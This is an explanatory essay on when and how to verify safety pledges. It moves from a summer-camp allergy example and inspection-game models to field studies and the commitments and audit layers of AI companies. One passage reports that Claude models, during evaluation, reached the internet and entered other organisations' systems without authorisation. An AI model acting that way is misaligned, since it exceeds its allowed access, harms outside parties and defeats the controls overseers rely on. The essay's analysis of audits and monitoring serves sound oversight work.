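# Checking whether safety pledges are kept: when and how to verify, from arms control to AI companies

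## What a pledge leaves unknown

A pledge is a stated commitment to do something or to refrain from it, whether or not it is legally binding. States pledge to limit their weapons, and factories pledge to limit what they release into rivers. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (known as frontier developers) have pledged to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, most recently, to bring in outside auditors. Most of these pledges are voluntary. Readers can learn from a pledge what the company intends, or at least what its leaders want others to think they intend. Finding out whether the company did what it promised takes separate evidence, and verification is the effort to get that evidence.

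### Principals, agents and checks

Suppose a parent is about to send a child with a severe peanut allergy to summer camp, and the camp's director promises that the kitchen will be free of nuts. Economists call the parent the principal, the person or body that relies on a promise. The director is the agent, the person or organisation that made the promise or must carry it out. (An "AI agent", by contrast, is a piece of software.) If the parent phones on Wednesday and the director says all is well, that answer is a self-report, the agent's own account of whether it kept its pledge.

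A check is an attempt to learn the same thing from evidence that does not depend only on the agent's word, and whoever carries it out is the checker. The parent could read the supplier's invoices, or ask a laboratory to test a swab from the kitchen counter for peanut protein.

In practice, there is no sharp line between self-reports and checks. If the director hands over a folder of invoices, the supplier wrote them, but the director chose which ones to include. Similarly, much of the evidence about AI safety comes from companies publishing the results of tests that their own staff designed, ran and selected. These results are worth reading, but how much they prove depends on what the company could have left out without anyone noticing.

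Checks also differ in when they happen. Inspecting every delivery at the camp gate and sending back anything with nuts in it prevents a breach, while testing the leftovers on Saturday finds one only after the children have eaten. The Saturday test is still useful because the parent can take the child home, and the director may run a more careful kitchen knowing that the test is coming. But it can't help a child whose first exposure is fatal. The gate inspection can miss food that doesn't arrive in a delivery, such as a peanut bar in a counsellor's rucksack.

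Public release is the obvious point at which to check an AI model, since a developer can refuse to release it until it passes certain tests. But some harm occurs earlier, during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. A check at release would have come too late to prevent any of these.

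### Four ways a pledge fails

The camp director may have made the promise only to win the booking, without meaning to keep it. Nobody can inspect intentions, but keeping the promise costs money, and spending leaves traces. A parent who visits in May, a month before camp opens, can ask whether the director has changed suppliers or bought separate pans. Similarly, an outsider can ask an AI company, well before a pledge falls due, who is working on it and with what budget and computing time. If months have passed and there is nothing to show, the pledge was probably empty. Finding the pans proves less, since a director who expects the visit can buy them without planning to use them.

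A sincere director can fail too, for example if the only baker in the district uses the same ovens for walnut bread. Inspectors checking the preparations would find the budget in place and the pans in use, and only a test of the bread would reveal the problem. Developers face this risk whenever they promise that a safeguard will hold. A company may sincerely want to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and still not know whether its filters work until skilled people have tried to get past them.

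The director may also change the promise. In July the camp's website reads "nut-free kitchen", and in August it reads "we take care with nuts". Each statement may have been true when it was posted. To catch the change, a checker needs a dated copy of the old wording to compare with the new. A checker can easily save a copy of a public pledge, but needs inside access to get a copy of an internal rule. A change is not always a breach, because rules about a fast-moving technology need revising. An agent who announces a revision and gives reasons treats the principal better than one who quietly edits the page, though the principal still has to notice that the promise it relied on is gone. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI openly revised its safety policy to add that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

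In the last kind of failure, someone who works for the person who made the promise breaks it without their knowledge. The director sincerely promised that there would be no nuts in the building, paid for the effort and told the whole kitchen. Then a temporary cook runs short of oil and opens a bottle of peanut oil. The director will still say there are no nuts, and harder questioning will not help, because the director does not know about the oil. The checker has to go to the kitchen, preferably on a day nobody chose in advance, take swabs and talk to the cooks without the director in the room. At an AI company, the checker has to read logs and raw test records, ask engineers what they did, and compare the answers with what the executives believe.

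All four failures look the same from the dining hall, but they call for different responses. A principal may want to drop an agent who lied, help one who lacked the means, renegotiate with one who changed the terms, and press one with careless staff to supervise them better. If a check shows only that something went wrong, the principal has to guess which response fits.

### Who relies on whom in an AI company

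At the camp, the director makes a promise to the parent, and the cooks make one to the director. AI safety pledges have the same two layers. The public and governments rely on a company, whose board and executives rely in turn on the researchers who test a model, the engineers who set up the closed test environment, and the security team. A chief executive who signs a pledge is therefore the public's agent and the staff's principal.

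Checking one of these relationships does not check the other. A board that examines its staff's work thoroughly and keeps the results to itself will know whether the company kept its word, but the public will learn nothing. An outside auditor who interviews only executives will learn only what executives think is happening. The two checks can also conflict, because executives have strong reason to want to hear about a failure by their staff and some reason to want nobody else to hear about it.

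### What the companies have pledged

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others joined later. In short form, the companies promised to:

1. test their systems before release, with both internal and outside teams attacking them to find weaknesses;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
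3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell when sound or images come from AI;
6. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do and where their use is appropriate;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
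8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

These commitments differ greatly in how well an outsider can check them. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a model's limits, but judging how well it protects its model weights requires inside access. It is hard to say what would break a promise to "prioritise" research, because the text sets no amount. Researchers have nonetheless used public evidence to score the companies against these commitments.

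The pledges made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by the South Korean and British governments, were more exact. Sixteen companies, later joined by several more, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what it would do if a model came near them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also promised to publish a policy covering all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried it out. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

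A safety framework is a developer's published account of which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by the time of the Seoul summit. Usually, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, describes the tests for it, and lists the security measures and limits on use that apply once a model has that ability. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one, and it can also rewrite the framework.

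Some public statements are too general to check. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of talks that King Charles III convened with AI companies, officials and academics. One of the ten principles is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). The principles set out values and limits and do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026). Writing them down may be sensible, but they give a checker nothing to measure.

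### The White House accord and its four layers

The most important recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The executives signed for Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Elon Musk). Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges, did not sign this one.

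The text fills about a page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer is a set of internal controls to monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second layer is an internal team responsible for making sure that the controls work and any problems are fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

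Banks and listed companies have long worked this way. The reason, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, is that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. The arrangement works best against failures by staff, because it gives directors several accounts of the work besides the one that comes through the chief executive. A capable auditor might also find that a safeguard everyone trusted does not work.

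The audit is much weaker against a company that sets itself an easy task. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed a filter to catch only crude requests for help with a toxin, an honest auditor could report that it operates as intended. The accord contains no standard for whether the filter is good enough for the danger, and no promise like the one made in Seoul to hold a model back when the risk is too high. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so some of this may come later.

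### What the accord leaves open

Each company may choose its own auditor, and the accord does not define independence or set rules for auditors' qualifications or methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and that a firm might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the gap is plain from the accord's text. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats this freedom as a merit because it spares the industry a government licensing scheme. Licensing can be slow and clumsy, but a rule on conflicts of interest would not require it.

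Publication matters more for anyone outside the companies. The accord does not require companies to publish an audit, so the public may have to rely on what they choose to tell it, as The National Law Review observes. In the summer camp example, the inspector reports to the director, who then phones the parent. The audit gives the board a check, but the public still receives a self-report, though one that mentions an auditor. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to answer to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* That would at least let the government check the companies.

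The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and it puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also does not settle what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break a public promise. The agency would first have to learn of the breach, and the accord does not oblige anyone to report it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that existing security laws would punish neglect. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage has happened.

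The September text had no dates. The administration and the six companies agreed some on 3 December 2026, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company committed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce the technical controls |
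| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee, which will review compliance |

With these dates, anyone can tell whether a company is late, which was not possible in October. In September, the companies promised to "partner with" an auditor who would assess the controls. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes the December statement, in which the companies will "hire" an auditor "to monitor model safety". The new wording could mean a broader job or just be looser phrasing. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

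## When a check is worth its cost

A check costs money, takes up the agent's time and can offend people who were keeping their word. But it may reveal a breach while the principal can still act on it, and an agent who expects a check may decide not to commit a breach at all. Both benefits depend on a few quantities that the principal can usually estimate, at least roughly.

### How often to check a tempted agent

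Suppose the camp kitchen could save $200 a week by switching to a sauce that contains peanuts. If the parents found out, the director would lose $2,000 in refunds and cancelled bookings. When the kitchen uses the sauce, a laboratory swab finds peanut only half the time, because the cooks wipe the counters. In hundreds of dollars, the gain from a breach is g = 2 and the penalty is F = 20. The detection rate, the probability that a check finds a breach if there is one, is d = 0.5. The parents have to choose p, the probability that they order a swab in any given week.

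A director who uses the sauce saves g for certain, but pays F only if the parents order a swab that week and the swab finds peanut. The chance of both is p·d, so the expected penalty is p·d·F. A director who cares only about money will keep the pledge if

g ≤ p·d·F

With the numbers above, 10p must be at least 2, so p must be at least 0.2. Testing one week in five is enough, as long as the parents pick the weeks at random. If they always tested in the fifth week, the director could use the sauce in the other four.

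The parents could also test less often if they used a better swab or a larger penalty. A swab with d = 0.9 would lower the required rate to about one week in nine, and doubling the penalty instead would lower it to one in ten. An enormous penalty is easy to threaten, but it can't safely replace most of the testing, because only the penalty the director really expects will deter cheating. A camp with $5,000 in the bank can't pay a $50,000 fine, and principals often hesitate to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion. If the director expects a penalty below $400, even a test every week won't be enough, because the current swab misses the sauce half the time.

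False alarms also weaken deterrence, because the director can be penalized even when honest. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f, so the condition becomes g ≤ p·(d − f)·F. If the swab wrongly reports peanut in one honest week out of ten, f is 0.1 and the parents have to test one week in four. Avenhaus and Canty note in *Inspector Leadership* (2009) that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

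F is the hardest of these quantities to estimate for AI companies. The White House accord has no formal penalties, so a company that broke it would risk losing its reputation and some customers and staff, and might face a stricter law. The gain from a breach could be large, for example if skipping a slow test let a company release a model weeks before a rival. If companies expect to gain more from a breach than they would lose, even a competent audit of every model will not deter them.

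All of this applies only to deliberate breaches. A director who doesn't know that the baker uses the same ovens for walnut bread will not respond to a bigger fine. A check is still useful in that case, but only because it can find the breach.

### Why the principal is tempted to stop checking

So far, the parents have simply picked a rate. But they also have to keep paying for swabs, and if the director is behaving well, each swab looks like a waste of money. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game, and much of the early work on it concerned arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, including cases in which the inspected party can falsify data and the inspector can make only a few visits.

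Say a swab costs the parents c = 1 ($100), and finding the sauce in time saves them L = 40 (a $4,000 hospital bill, leaving aside anything worse). The average results for each side, in hundreds of dollars, are:

| | Kitchen keeps the pledge | Kitchen uses the sauce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents test | Parents −1, director 0 | Parents −21, director −8 |
| Parents don't test | Parents 0, director 0 | Parents −40, director +2 |

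The −21 is the price of the swab plus half the $4,000 loss, since the swab catches the sauce half the time. The director's −8 is the saving of 2 minus half the penalty.

No cell in this table is stable. If the parents never test, the director uses the sauce, which makes the parents want to test every week. If they test every week, the director stops, and the parents would rather save their $100. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is for both sides to act unpredictably.

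To find it, let q be the probability that the kitchen uses the sauce. A test costs c and saves d·L whenever the sauce is there, so on average it saves q·d·L. The parents are indifferent between testing and not testing when these are equal:

q = c/(d·L) = 1/(0.5 × 40) = 0.05

The parents should test if they think the chance of a breach is above 5% and save their money if they think it is below that. The director is still indifferent when p = 0.2. In equilibrium, the parents test in 20% of weeks and the kitchen uses the sauce in 5% of weeks.

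The penalty does not appear in the formula for q. If the parents doubled it to $4,000, the director would be deterred for a while, but the parents would then find testing no longer worth its cost and cut back until the director was indifferent again. Tests would fall from 20% of weeks to 10%, breaches would stay at 5%, and the parents would still lose $200 a week on average. Cheaper or better tests do reduce breaches. The breach rate would fall to 2.5% at $50 a swab, or to about 2.8% with d = 0.9.

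Real people don't randomise this exactly, and they seldom know each other's costs. But the mechanism is familiar. After a few quiet years, a government decides its inspectorate is too big and shrinks it, and firms notice that they are less likely to be inspected.

### Committing to a rate in advance

The parents' trouble comes from deciding each week whether to test. Suppose they instead announce in June that they will test in 21% of weeks, chosen by lottery, and pay the laboratory in advance. The director would lose money on average by using the sauce, so never uses it. The parents spend $21 a week on swabs and nothing on hospital bills, about a tenth of what the game cost them without the announcement.

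Michael Maschler, an Israeli mathematician, worked out this idea in the 1960s, and game theorists call it inspector leadership. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it. Commitment also makes penalties useful again. If the director stood to lose $4,000, the parents could announce a rate just above 10% and spend half as much.

The announcement works only if the director believes it. By August the parents will have many clean results and good reason to cancel the remaining tests, since the tests will already have had their deterrent effect. They need something that makes cancelling hard, such as a prepaid contract, a law that fixes the number of inspections, or a lottery that someone else runs. The White House accord does not fix how often a company's auditor must check or how much the company must spend. A board that wanted the deterrent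 effect could set both in the auditor's contract before the first clean report arrives.

### Choosing which claims to check

Parents who can't test every week can still be selective about what they test. The economist Robert Townsend worked out the logic in a 1979 paper on what he called costly state verification. A lender finances a business whose profits only the owner can see, but the lender can pay to inspect the books. If repayment depended on the profit the owner reported, the owner would always report a low one. Inspecting the books every year would prevent this, but it would be expensive.

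Townsend's solution looks like an ordinary loan. The owner promises a fixed repayment of, say, $110. If the owner pays, the lender doesn't inspect the books. The repayment is $110 whether the profit was $150 or $300, so the owner gains nothing by lying about the profit. The lender inspects the books only if the owner claims to be unable to pay, because that claim would reduce the repayment, and then takes whatever money is there.

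Townsend's model allows the lender to demand money. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studies a principal who can order actions and inspect, but can't pay or charge the agent. If the principal can commit fully to a plan, the best plan imposes a common requirement, without inspection, on agents who can do the work efficiently. It leaves out the least efficient agents and sometimes inspects those in between. If an inspection confirms that an agent told the truth, the agent gets a reward, such as an easier requirement. An inspector can therefore encourage honest reports without fines.

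AI safety frameworks contain the kind of claim Townsend had in mind. A company that reports its new model has crossed a danger threshold takes on expensive security and limits on use, so it has little reason to report this falsely. It has more reason to report falsely that the model falls short of the threshold, because it then avoids those requirements. An auditor with limited time should spend most of it on reports of models below the threshold, especially those that came close to it.

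### What a clean result proves

Suppose that 30 of 100 camps with the same reputation use the sauce. A parent who knows only this should put the chance of a breach at any one camp at 30%. A laboratory then swabs all 100 kitchens, with d = 0.5 and no false alarms. It catches 15 of the 30 and passes the other 15, along with the 70 honest camps. Of the 85 camps with a clean result, 15 use the sauce, or about 18%. With d = 0.9, the laboratory would miss only three, so about 4% of the 73 camps with a clean result would be using the sauce.

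In general, if the suspicion before the check is s, the suspicion after a clean result is

s(1 − d) / (s(1 − d) + 1 − s)

A check that could never find anything has d = 0 and leaves the suspicion at 30%, even if the checker wrote a long report. Readers told that an auditor "found no problems" need to know d before drawing a conclusion. The value of d depends on what the checker could see, how much of it the checker sampled, and how well the agent could prepare.

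One way to measure d is to plant known breaches. The parents could smear peanut butter on a few trays and see how many the laboratory finds. AI companies can do the same by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking evaluators to look for it, though the planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

Repeating a weak check helps if the second check can catch what the first missed. If two independent swabs each have a 50% chance of detecting the sauce when it is there (d = 0.5), and both come back clean, the suspicion falls from 30% to about 10%. But if both miss the sauce because the cooks wipe the same counter before every visit, the second swab adds almost nothing, and the parents would do better to test the food.

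A clean result also goes out of date. An agent who knows that passing an inspection means a few months without another can behave well for the inspection and slack off afterwards. The principal should become somewhat more suspicious again as time passes, and keep a small chance of a second inspection soon after the first.

### Audits of village roads in Java

Economists have tested some of this in the field. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average grant was about $8,900, more than a village's usual annual budget. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by, for instance, colluding with a supplier to inflate a receipt or claiming wages for neighbours who had worked for free.

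Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government's audit agency. After the villages received their grants but before building began, Olken arranged for 283 of them, chosen at random by subdistrict, to be told that they would certainly be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. To show that the threat was real, they visited one village in each of these subdistricts during construction.

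To measure theft independently of the auditors, Olken had a team of engineers dig ten square holes, 40 centimetres on a side, in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads, with no theft, to measure normal losses.

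In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Most estimates of the drop were close to eight percentage points, though one way of analysing the road data alone gave only about five. The main audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, and villages that had already had a visit during construction did no better than the others, so the threat of an audit probably reduced theft, rather than anything the auditors corrected.

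Still, theft had fallen by less than a third even though the chance of an audit had risen 25-fold. The deterrence condition suggests why. Even when p = 1, an official will steal if the gain is greater than d·F, and here both d and F were low. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or purchases without written bids, and they seldom had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. The main penalty was embarrassment and perhaps a lost election. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in those villages.

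An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken estimates a net benefit of about $250 per village after adding the value of a longer-lasting road and subtracting the villagers' time and the burden of the taxes that paid for the audits. A lower audit rate might have produced an even larger net benefit, because the cost rises with every audit while the deterrent effect probably levels off. For example, if auditing half the villages had achieved 80% of the reduction in theft, that reduction minus the cost of the audits would have averaged about $207 per village instead of $133.

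The auditors checked accounts and construction but not hiring, and some of the misconduct moved there. In the audited villages, more of the jobs went to relatives of the people in charge. Those being checked often respond to a narrow check this way, so anyone who looks only at what was checked will overestimate what the check achieved.

Olken also tried a cheaper approach, in which villagers did the checking. In some villages, hundreds of households received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, and theft of wages fell sharply, but theft of materials didn't, and overall losses barely changed. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their own pay. Everyone would have gained from a thicker layer of gravel, so each villager could leave questions about materials to someone else. Members of the public who rely on an AI company's pledge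 are in a similar position, since few would gain enough from checking it to do so themselves.

### Danish taxpayers and third-party records

Road builders in Java could hide theft because nobody else kept a full record of what went into the road. In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured what difference this makes, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

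People concealed about 0.3% of the income that an employer or bank had already reported, but roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that others reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

The same people were honest about their salaries and much less honest about their side earnings, so differences in character can't explain the gap. The two kinds of income differed in how much the tax authority could see. A principal who can get routine records from someone with no stake in the pledge may need few special checks, and can save them for matters that only the agent can observe. For example, cloud providers' bills could help confirm how much computing time an AI company has used on a safety project, but they wouldn't show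 whether the work was any good.

### When checking does harm

Some agents do more than they have to because the principal trusts them, and they may stop if the principal checks on them. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a 2006 laboratory experiment. Each agent received 120 points and could give any number to a principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a small minimum or leave the choice free. If agents cared only about money, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so requiring a minimum would always help the principal.

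In practice, requiring a minimum often left principals worse off. When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if controlled. When it was 10, they gave about 23 if left free and 17.5 if controlled. A minimum of 20 no longer made principals clearly worse off, because it made the selfish agents give so much. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they had taken it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

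Later work supports a weaker version of this result. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the study and classes its outcome as mixed. In that 2012 repeat, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the experiment four more times and again found that control made some agents less generous. But the loss was usually too small to cancel out what principals gained from the minimum.

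How a principal introduces a control also matters. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in a 2011 experiment that the hidden costs disappeared when the control did not single out one agent, or when it protected something that already belonged to the principal. *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2017) emphasizes restraint, and agents may reward a principal who could have controlled them but chose not to. A principal whose rules require the same checks for everybody gives up any such reward, but doesn't insult anyone in particular.

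In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024) worked with a large German bakery chain whose staff complained about checklists. They asked workers and managers how useful each list was and how long it took, and the company then dropped two of the slowest and least useful lists in a random half of its shops. Sales rose in those shops and fewer shop managers quit. The benefits were concentrated in shops where regional managers had predicted that dropping the lists would help. This is good evidence against useless checks, but the experiment did not test the effect of dropping useful ones, such as fridge checks.

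Falk and Kosfeld's experiment also differs from checking a pledge. Their agents were deciding how much to give away, everyone could see the result, and the principal's control was to set a minimum, not to inspect. An agent who has made a pledge owes the principal something and may be able to hide a failure to deliver it. Checking is most likely to lower effort when the principal depends on work that nobody measures, and when the check singles people out or takes time from the work without finding much. Researchers looking for unknown flaws in an AI model do a lot of this unmeasured work. Logging their every keystroke might give the company more complete records but make the researchers less curious. The argument that checking lowers effort is much weaker for checks on the company itself, which has to consider its shareholders and rivals and is unlikely to add safeguards in return for being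 trusted.

### A rule for deciding

Whether to check depends on the harm that timely discovery of a breach would prevent (L), the agent's gain from a breach (g) compared with the penalty (F), the chance that a breach would come to light in time without a check (v), and the cost of checking (c). That cost should include the agent's time and any loss of goodwill as well as the checker's fee.

For a single check, the principal needs a suspicion q, which should allow for honest failure as well as cheating. The check is worth making if

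q·(1 − v)·d·L > c

With the camp's numbers and v = 0, the threshold is 5%, as in the inspection game. If half of all breaches would be discovered in time without the check, it rises to 10%.

A principal who can commit to a programme of checks should also count the breaches it deters. The rate has to be high enough that

v + (1 − v)·p·d ≥ g/F

where the left side is the total chance that a breach comes to light. If the parents would hear about the sauce by other means 5% of the time, they need to test only about one week in ten. If they would hear about it 10% of the time, the director has nothing to gain from it and they need no tests for deterrence. Even with v = 0, testing one week in five costs only $20 a week on average. It pays for itself if there is more than a 1 in 200 chance that an unchecked director would use the sauce in a given week, a far lower bar than the 5% for a single test.

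By this rule, some AI pledges need hardly any checking. If a company promises to publish a safety framework by a certain date, v is close to 1 and anyone can see whether it did. A promise to protect model weights needs more checking, because a theft may leave no public trace, managers would like to trim the constant expense of good security, and a stolen model can't be recalled. For such a promise, the principal should set a rate of unannounced tests in advance and pay for them before the results come in.

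Random checks are not enough when one breach could cause a disaster, because no company can pay a penalty in proportion to the harm and the agent may breach its pledge by accident. The principal then has to check before every dangerous step. If a breach would do 100,000 times as much damage as a check costs, and the check has a 50% chance of finding it, the check is worth making whenever the chance of a hidden breach is above 1 in 50,000.

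## Checking a pledge against the public record

Someone with no access to a company can still compare what it promised with what it has published. This takes hours or days of reading and requires no permission, so it is worth doing even when there is little reason to suspect a breach. Anyone doing a more expensive check can then skip the questions that public documents already answer.

### From a promise to a list of questions

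Suppose the camp's website reads "Our kitchen is nut-free and our cooks are fully trained in allergies." A parent who asks only whether the camp kept its promise will end up with a general impression. To get an answer that another parent could repeat, the parent can take six steps:

1. Save the text and note the date. A copy in a public web archive is better than a screenshot, because nobody can accuse the parent of altering it.
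2. Split the text into claims that could turn out to be false. "Fully trained" might become "every cook who worked in July had passed an allergy course". If the wording has two reasonable readings, write down both.
3. Name the evidence that would settle each claim, for yes and for no, before looking for any. Someone who sets the standard afterwards will be tempted to accept whatever has turned up.
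4. Score each claim. Ideally, two people do this separately and then compare, since a disagreement often means that the question was vague.
5. Record "cannot tell" separately from "no". If the camp has published no certificates, the cooks may be untrained, or the certificates may be in a drawer.
6. Return on fixed dates and compare the current text with the saved copy. If the camp has changed it, score the camp against both versions.

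Counting "cannot tell" separately from "no" makes a large difference to the total. Suppose a checker has 30 questions about whether a company kept its promises, and answers 15 with "yes", 3 with "no" and 12 with "cannot tell". The company has kept between 50% and 90% of its promises. A checker who counted every unanswered question as a failure would report 50%, without showing that the true figure could be as high as 90%.

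### The accord's promise of an auditor

Under the White House accord, an independent outside auditor will assess whether each company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Before breaking this statement into parts, a checker has to decide whether it is a promise. Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord says companies "should" implement the four layers, which sounds like advice. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a later passage in which the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. A checker who has saved both passages can fairly treat the outside audit as a pledge.

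It breaks down into six questions, which a checker would ask about each company separately:

| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no | Due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company hire an outside auditor in time? | A dated announcement that names the auditor, and the auditor's confirmation | An admission that it has no auditor, or a contract with a later date | 31 December 2026 |
| Is the auditor independent? | The auditor's own list of its other work for the company and its financial ties to it, with nothing that conflicts | Shares in the company, or a past role in designing the controls | On hiring |
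| Has the auditor finished an assessment? | A dated statement from the auditor | The auditor's statement that it has not | No date |
| Did the assessment cover every area that the accord names? | A published description of its scope | A scope that leaves out, say, chemical threats | No date |
| Were the controls operating as intended? | The auditor's published conclusion | A failure that the auditor reports | No date |
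| Did the board committee get the auditor's report? | A statement from the committee, which the auditor confirms | A director's account of getting only a summary from managers | No date |

Anyone will be able to answer the question about hiring in January 2027. Because the accord doesn't define independence, the checker has to supply a definition and should publish it with the result so that readers can disagree with it. The answers about scope will be hard to compare across companies because, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method.

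The rest may stay at "cannot tell" for a long time, since the accord does not require publication or set a deadline. A checker can choose a review date, such as the end of 2027, and then report any company that has had a year and shown no sign of a finished audit. That would not prove a breach, but the company would have to explain the delay or let readers draw their own conclusions.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

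In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the eight commitments of 2023 against the public record. They covered all 16 companies that signed: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording wherever they could. The promise to prioritise research on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Because words like "empower" are vague, they also wrote a test for each question. To get the point for empowering its safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

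Wang and colleagues used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the others by discussion. The team attributes many of the disagreements to vague commitments. It published every score with its justification, so a company can look up why it didn't get a point.

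All 30 questions have the same weight, so each of the eight commitments counts in proportion to its number of questions. Public reporting has seven questions and makes up 23% of the total score, while rewards for outsiders who find flaws have two and make up 7%. Protecting model weights makes up 10%, so a company could score 90% without publishing anything about how it protects them.

The average score was 52% (other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%). OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The later group still had 15 months to publish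 something, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business was closer to what the commitments required.

A high score shows that a company's published conduct matches its pledge, but not whether the pledge worked, because the company might have done the same things without it. For example, every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also report this to sell their models.

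Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

### Silence or misconduct

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the 17% doesn't prove that most AI companies leave their models unguarded. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

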